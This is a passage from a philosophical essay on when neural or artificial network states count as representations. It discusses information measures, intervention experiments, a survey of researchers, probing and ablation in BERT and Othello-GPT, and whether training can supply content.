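invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of the apples are ripe, and that the response is high for 90% of the ripe ones and low for 90% of the unripe ones. There is one bit of uncertainty about whether an apple is ripe. The response removes about 0.53 bits of it, so its sensitivity is about 0.53.

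A high score can be misleading. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. The researchers would have to include apples that stay green when ripe, so that a response to colour would carry no information about ripeness among the green apples.

None of these measures shows that the response is functional, by which Pohl and colleagues mean that the brain uses it. A response is functional if later processes that rely on information about ripeness get that information from the response. One relevant statistical method measures intersection information, the information that s, r and b have in common. Suppose that some cells respond both to ripeness and to hunger, and that hungry people eat every apple they see. The cells carry information about ripeness, but they predict eating only because they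 reflect hunger. There is no intersection information about ripeness in this case, and measuring the two correlations separately would not reveal this.

Even this measure cannot establish use. Activity from the cells that do guide the decision might spill over into a neighbouring area, which would then share information with both the apple and the decision without affecting the decision. Pohl and colleagues accept that no observational data can exclude this possibility, because some unrecorded activity might always be the real cause. They therefore especially value direct interventions on the response that leave the stimulus and the task unchanged.

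Pohl and colleagues' best example comes from the middle temporal area, or MT, where neurons respond most strongly to movement in particular directions. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome found that stimulating MT neurons tuned to one direction biased monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction. Other researchers found that damaging MT in monkeys impaired their perception of motion specifically. Stimulating a different region, the lateral intraparietal area, changed how quickly the monkeys reported a given direction. Pohl and colleagues take this to suggest that the lateral intraparietal area represents how strong the evidence for that direction is, rather than the direction itself.

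These experiments link specific changes in the vehicle to specific changes in what the animal does, as Cao asks, and the animal's report is one that only a whole organism can give. But the criterion also allows weaker evidence, since an intervention may count even if it affects only later neural processing. For example, stimulating the frontal eye field increased the information that visual area V4 carried about a stimulus. By Cao's 2012 standard, V4 is a doubtful receiver, and an effect on it would be at most a step towards showing that the animal uses the signal.

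### Krakauer and Ramsey's objection

John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions* sets the standard too low. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that the paper overstates what we gain by positing neural representations. They think we could explain and predict just as much by treating the neural state as a "causal mediator", a link in the chain between the stimulus and the behaviour.

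In the MT experiments, moving dots cause activity in MT, which causes the monkey to report a direction. Electrical stimulation produces similar activity without the usual cause, so the monkey gives a similar report. This causal explanation predicts the result without mentioning content. Adding that the activity represents leftward motion, and that the electrode made it misrepresent the dots, seems to yield no new predictions.

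One can sort the monkey's reports into right and wrong ones by comparing them with the dots, without attributing content to anything in between. A defender of representation therefore can't rely on the argument that the notion of error is useful for sorting them. I(s; r) and the other measures don't help either, since a causal mediator could score well on all of them and also pass the test of intervention. The objection succeeds on this point, because the four criteria together can show that a state carries information that affects behaviour, but something more is needed to show that it represents.

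Krakauer and Ramsey want that further evidence to show, among other things, how higher-level computational operations consume the state. For MT, one might ask whether the monkey can combine the same activity with a newly learned rule, or remember it and use it later for a different purpose. If it can, researchers would have some reason to treat the activity as a record of motion that the monkey can draw on, and not just as a trigger for one response. This requirement resembles the restriction suggested by Krakauer's example of the stretch reflex, and it has the same drawback, because simple animals may have few operations of the required kind.

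Some contributors to the same special issue would look elsewhere for the evidence. Sprevak and Fallon report that Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan identify neural representations with "latent structures" that govern the entire organism's behaviour, and that Kevin Mitchell starts from what is good or bad for the organism's continued existence. Like Cao's 2012 paper, both proposals shift attention from single cells to the animal. Kenneth Aizawa argues instead that scientists may infer an unobserved representation because it best explains behaviour, without first finding any activity that varies with its content. Such an inference might justify believing that a rat has a record of where the food is, but it would not identify the cells that hold it.

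### Do researchers care about use?

Philosophers who say a representation must have a consumer might be imposing a requirement that scientists do not share. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to try to find out. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people. Favela and Machery analyzed responses from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, excluding, among others, anyone who gave the same numerical answer throughout.

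Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures, mostly of faces and houses. They then rated six ways of describing the activity, from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree". The activity might represent the stimulus, be about it, identify it, carry information about it, respond to it or process it. Each scenario tested a different assumption:

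| Scenario | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron or a whole brain area | No significant effect |
| Specificity | Activity for faces only, or for houses too | More agreement overall when for faces only |
| Function | Correlation alone, or also a place in a larger network | No evidence of an effect on "represents" |
| Error | Nothing; a face area once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists would not call it misrepresentation |

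The scenario about function matters most for Cao's argument. All participants read about a brain area whose activity correlated perfectly with a stimulus, and some also read, with two diagrams, that the area belonged to a network involved in recognising faces. Across all six descriptions, the added information made a tiny difference (p = 0.009, about 0.2% of the variation in answers), which did not reach the threshold of 0.005 that Favela and Machery had set in advance. The effect of specificity was clear (p < 0.001, about 3%). They found no evidence that describing a function made people more willing to say that the area represents the stimulus.

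The result suggests that telling researchers about a brain area's downstream connections is not enough to change how they describe the area. It does not show that neuroscientists reject the demand for a consumer. In the scenario, the area's place in a network gives it a Cummins-style function, which is just its causal contribution to a larger system. Someone who holds Cao's view could reasonably think that a diagram of connections gives little evidence about whether anything relies on the area's response to faces.

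Most participants said that cognition involves representations, yet on average neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus or processed it. They also refused to call the response to a house a misrepresentation. Favela and Machery suggest that these researchers may not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which cannot be wrong. But some of them may have had a good reason to refuse. If error depends on what a consumer needs, a scenario that describes only a stray response gives no grounds for calling it an error.

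The survey led Favela and Machery to suggest that scientists might reform the concept of representation or eliminate it. Richmond (2023) replies in a commentary that this follows only if the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Researchers model traffic with fluid mechanics, but asking them whether traffic is a fluid would be pointless. One would have to study what scientists can do with the concept of representation to learn what it contributes.

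Favela and Machery later returned to their results in *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*, and Cao, Egan and Krakauer each published a commentary. By then Favela and Machery had become more tolerant. Krakauer writes in *Where did real representations go* that they proposed that the term "representation" probably refers to nothing real, and that scientists should welcome its imprecision because it helps different fields compare their work. Krakauer calls this a sad fate for so deep and important a concept.

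In a commentary, Cao challenges the survey itself. As Middlebrooks summarises it, people can use "representation" confidently in various ways that the survey may not have captured. The data do not refute this. Favela and Machery point out that the answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so there were not two confident camps whose answers averaged out to the middle. But a neuroscientist who knows several meanings of the word, and cannot tell which one is meant, may well choose the middle too. To separate this from real uncertainty, a new survey would have to specify a meaning or give participants a task in which only one makes sense.

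Favela and Machery also published a reply to the three commentaries. On the podcast, Machery described three options: reform the concept, eliminate it, or understand why such an unclear concept works so well in science. The third option had been an afterthought in the original paper but became more important during the exchange. Favela still preferred elimination. Machery had grown sceptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or alter the definitions philosophers offer them. Cao suggested temperature as a counterexample, since the scientists who used that concept had improved it themselves. Machery agreed that it was a good counterexample but added that the process had taken hundreds of years.

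## When an artificial network can be said to represent a feature

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones its designers want. Neuroscientists can record from only some of a rat's brain cells and can seldom change one without disturbing others, but anyone with full access to a network can read every activation and set any of them to any value. Baker and colleagues point out that analysing what a network represents is not trivial even with this access. For example, someone could list every weight and activation in a network that sorts apples without referring to apples.

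### What Cao says about networks

Cao's 2022 article is mainly about neuroscience, but she thinks similar questions arise about deep neural networks and gives the same answer for both. She calls her position representational pragmatism, which fits Mace and Roskies' reading of her as a pragmatist about vehicles as well as contents. On this view, something counts as a representation if researchers can identify it repeatedly and if manipulating it has the effects they would expect from its supposed role.

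Robins and De Brigard, in *Introduction to the Topical Collection ‘Locating Representations in the Brain’*, contrast Cao's approach with Millikan's. Millikan applies an established theory to neuroscience and tells researchers to look for the users of neural representations, while Cao starts from what researchers do with their tools. She uses "probe" for any tool that finds causal structure, including microelectrodes and brain scanners, whereas in AI it usually means a decoder trained on a network's activations. In Robins and De Brigard's summary of her view, a successful probe is preliminary evidence of a representation, and researchers must still ask whether the system uses the structure the probe extracts.

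Cao's reference list includes an early example of probing in AI, *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, by Christopher Manning and colleagues (2020). They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which had learned by guessing missing words, without grammatical labels. Manning and colleagues found that a simple linear transformation of BERT's activations placed the words of a sentence at distances that roughly matched their distances in its grammatical tree. In "the man with the children waves", for example, "man" and "waves" are neighbours in the tree although other words separate them in the sentence. The result showed that the activations contain information about grammar in an accessible form, but not that BERT relies on this information when it guesses a word.

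### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability*, the 2026 paper by Baker, Cao and others, distinguishes three levels at which researchers think about representations.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | What researchers can study | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It carries information about something | What information a layer keeps about its input | Which of many correlated things it is about, and when it is wrong |
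| 2. Usable | Its information is relevant to a goal and in a format the system could read | How the system could possibly do a task | Whether the system uses the information |
| 3. Used | It affects what happens downstream | How the system actually does the task | Often its exact format and content |

A network that recognises objects in photographs shows how the questions differ. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the photograph itself, so at Level 1 it is unclear what the later layers add. At Level 2, they put the information into a more usable format. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear probe could recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or the output. Level 3 would require changing the activity that carries the pose and checking whether the network's answers change.

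Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each allows research that the others would hinder. An engineer who retrains a network for a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later. Someone might memorise a foreign phrase by its sound and understand it only after learning the language. The levels are also not cumulative, since an experiment can show that a system uses a state without revealing the state's format.

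At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place themselves on a chart. Some reported that they thought about representations in terms of use but published claims only about usability. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but this is the pattern one would expect if use is harder to demonstrate than information.

### A unit that tracks colour

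As an illustration, imagine a network that estimates the weight of an apple from a photograph. One of its hidden units has a high activation, *c*, for red apples and a low one for green apples. A probe that reads only this unit predicts the colour of apples in new photographs with 98% accuracy. But the output layer gives the unit a weight of zero:

estimate = 0 × c + contributions from other units

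Changing the value of *c* does not change the estimate. At Level 1, the unit represents colour, and at Level 2, its format is fully usable, although colour may be irrelevant to the task. At Level 3, the unit represents nothing. If the network overestimated the weight of a green apple and a researcher attributed the error to the network misrepresenting the apple as red, the explanation would be false even if the probe was accurate.

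Now add a second output, which opens one of two chutes:

chute signal = 5 × c + contributions from other units

If someone sets *c* to its usual value for red apples while the photograph shows a green one, the apple goes down the chute for red apples. The unit responds to photographs exactly as before, and the probe is no more accurate. The unit has become a representation at Level 3 only because something now reads it.

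Suppose next that every red apple the network has received was ripe and every green one was unripe. Raising *c* still sends an apple down the first chute, but it would do so whether the unit meant "red" or "ripe". The intervention shows that the choice of chute depends on the unit, but it doesn't show what the unit means.

Using apples that stay green when ripe, as Pohl and colleagues suggest, could show that the unit responds to colour. But if the chutes exist to separate apples that are ready to sell, the consumer needs to sort by ripeness. On Millikan's theory, the unit would then seem to mean "ripe" and misrepresent a ripe green apple, while on Neander's it would seem to mean "red" and be correct. This is the same problem as with the frog and the fly, and perfect access to the network does not remove it.

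Knowing which concepts a network's features represent may not tell us which propositions the network represents, or how it uses them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system might also have the same proposition as a goal or as a description of the world.

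### Harding's three criteria

The Stanford philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns requirements of this kind into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. One of her examples is a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we have to know what it would take for BERT to represent parts of speech, and to misrepresent one.

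Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

The test for information is whether researchers can train a probe that succeeds on inputs it has not met before. Its error gives a minimum for the information in the activations:

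I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − probe's average loss

Pohl and colleagues use I for information and H for uncertainty. Z is the property, h is the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about the property that remains when the activations are known. The loss measures how badly the probe's probabilities fit the truth. If half of the apples are red, and the probe always gives its answer a probability of 98% and is right 98% of the time, its average loss is about 0.14 bits. The unit therefore removes at least 0.86 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about colour.

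Researchers test for use by removing the information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the system does the task worse. Harding calls this an ablation. In the apple network, one could hold *c* halfway between its usual values for red and green, so that the probe does no better than chance. The weight estimates would be as good as before, but apples would start going down the wrong chutes.

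Ablation is much harder in a real language model, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An ablation has to make the output of every successful and plausible probe less certain. She suggests that a plausible probe should usually be linear, and that it should not be larger than another probe of the same type that does equally well. This approach is sensible, but the verdict then depends on an assumption about which probes resemble the rest of the network. Harding regards fully specifying which probes are plausible as an open problem.

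It is also hard to ablate one feature and leave everything else unchanged. BERT can correctly fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" instead of "wave". It may do so by representing "man" as singular, "children" as plural, and "man" as the subject of the verb. The same activations may carry information about both grammatical number and sentence structure. An ablation meant to remove number could therefore also damage the information about structure, and BERT's answers would then get worse because of that damage rather than the loss of number.

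On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. Her tests for this use two interventions, called "modify" and "correct". For the sentence about waltzes, one could change the activations so that plausible probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then accepted the sentence, the researcher's explanation of the original error would be much more credible.

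*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of this proposal. It argues that criteria tied to a particular task make claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. By Harding's test, the unit in the apple network represents colour for choosing a chute but not for estimating weight, and some researchers would rather know simply whether it represents colour. This is a drawback, but a general claim would have to rest on the results for each task. If the same activations passed the test on many tasks, researchers could reasonably stop mentioning the tasks.

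The paper also rejects the criterion of misrepresentation because, it argues, neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes, but adds requirements of coherence and uniformity that have no general counterpart for properties such as grammatical number. The criterion is still worth keeping where the aim is to explain failures. An incorrect state causes no error unless something uses it, but a researcher who wants to know why BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes needs to be able to say that a state was wrong.

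### A board that the model never saw

The best-known experiment to combine a probe with an intervention on a language model of this kind used the board game Othello, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes it as a case study. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from lists of earlier moves. They didn't show it a board or tell it the rules. They could still use probes to determine from its activations which squares were empty and which player's disc was on each of the others.

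Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probes indicated a different board, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board. Cao asks for this kind of specific link between vehicle and behaviour.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* observes that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world. That is correct, but by the same standard the unused colour unit would also represent. The intervention on Othello-GPT supports a stronger claim, that the model uses information about the board to predict moves. A defender of Krakauer and Ramsey could still describe the altered activations as causal mediators, but would have to include in that description a detailed correspondence between the activations and the squares of a board.

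### Layers, whole systems and people as consumers

Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as the process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task. Under this definition, the same state can have several users. The next layer of a network can use it, the whole network can use it to do its task, and a person outside the network can use it too.

Later layers are the easiest consumers to find, because the weights specify exactly which inputs they use. But they qualify as easily as the blood vessels that respond to neural firing, since any unit with a nonzero weight would count as a consumer of the previous layer's output. Cao's 2012 competence condition would exclude most later layers, because a layer is not itself rewarded for responding well. It therefore seems better to treat later layers as the route by which a state affects the task, and to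 look for the consumer in the system that performs the task.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a case where this answer might go too far. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, and asks what it means. Her bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that the bank gets information only from the network as a whole.

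The bank's reply confuses the user of a state with its vehicle. Even if the whole network performs the task, one part can still carry specific content, just as a few cells in a rat's hippocampus might record the location of food for the rat. If changing the number affected Lucie's score and other applicants' scores exactly as a history of missed payments would, there would be reason to think the number represents missed payments. If its effects varied with thousands of other numbers in no discernible way, the bank would be right about that number, and researchers would have to look for a larger pattern.

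The boundary of the system is often unclear. In Cappelen and Dever's story, another part of the bank's software reads the score and refuses the mortgage, so the score has a consumer outside SmartCredit but inside the bank. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about AI agents, which combine a language model with memory, tools and code they can run. The content might belong to a state of the language model, of a planning module or of the whole agent over time.

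The choice of boundary matters especially when the user is human. Someone could attach a probe to the unused colour unit and sort apples by its readings. The unit would then have a consumer, just as the paralysed man's motor cortex did once engineers had built their handwriting decoder. But it still would not explain the network's weight estimates. Baker and colleagues note that a new user can also change the content, as when a security system uses a person's brain waves only to identify that person.

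### Whether training can supply functions

Human readers can find meaning in almost any text, so a theory of content for language models has to account for whatever meaning would remain without those readers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call this intrinsic meaning. They discuss Bender and Koller's thought experiment in which an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and replies to both islanders itself. They may not notice, but the octopus has never encountered the coconuts and trees mentioned in the messages. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

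Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, however indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. Text meets the first condition because its authors live in the world and write about it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through long chains of books and instruments. The second condition is the demand that the state have a function, which training would have to give it.

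The colour unit shows how training might do so. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The effect of the colour unit on the error is a product:

effect of c on error = effect of output on error × outgoing weight

If the outgoing weight was always zero, the product was too, and training never adjusted the weights that determine the unit's response. The unit's match with colour was an accident of the network's starting values, so a historical theory gives it no function. The second output, by contrast, allows training to preserve or improve the match. Training might also have shaped the unit for some task and later reduced its outgoing weight to zero. This intermediate case is awkward because a historical theory might still give the unit content, although no intervention would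 show that anything uses it now.

Training is more like an animal's learning than like natural selection, because it usually modifies one network instead of choosing among many. Theorists who accept that learning can create functions therefore have little reason to deny that training can too. Harding credits Cao with observing that the functions of trained models are easier to specify than those of organisms, since their designers write down the objective. Harding adds that modern language models complicate this. They go through several stages of training with different objectives, and they can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. It is unclear whether learning from a prompt selects anything.

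Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If training preserves a state because it helps the chatbot give true answers, success depends on how the world is. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in limited domains, citing models trained on board games. They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images still needs a history in which tracking objects, not just patterns of pixels, contributed to success.

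The argument from fine-tuning is persuasive only where the training signal depends on the truth. SmartCredit learned from scores that human assessors gave past applicants, so its states may have the function of tracking which applicants are poor risks, or which ones an assessor would have judged to be poor risks. Likewise, people who rate a chatbot's answers reward those that seem true to them. If the truth and people's judgments always agreed during training, gradient descent received the same numbers either way and would have produced the same network. The designers' intentions might settle which one the network represents, but content that depends on those intentions seems less intrinsic.

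Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary on the Brains Blog, objected that engineers also tune the states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and that humans judge the success of both controllers and networks. One could reply to the second point that dogs' organs have functions even though human breeders select the dogs. The comparison with the controller is harder to answer. Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat represents the temperature. Anyone who thinks this counts too much as representation needs a further condition, such as Cao's flexibility or Sterelny's decoupling, and that condition would apply to networks too.

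Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, as Sprevak and Fallon report, argue that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from those of cognitive science and scientific modelling in its treatment of content, misrepresentation and use. Common practice gives them some support, since machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. In that sense, the unused colour unit is a representation and can never be wrong. But Harding points out that many explanations of what language models do rely on the stronger notion. Someone who says that BERT rejected a sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb is claiming that a state was wrong and that the error had an effect. The Othello-GPT findings suggest that some network states can support such claims, even if most of what the field calls representations would not.
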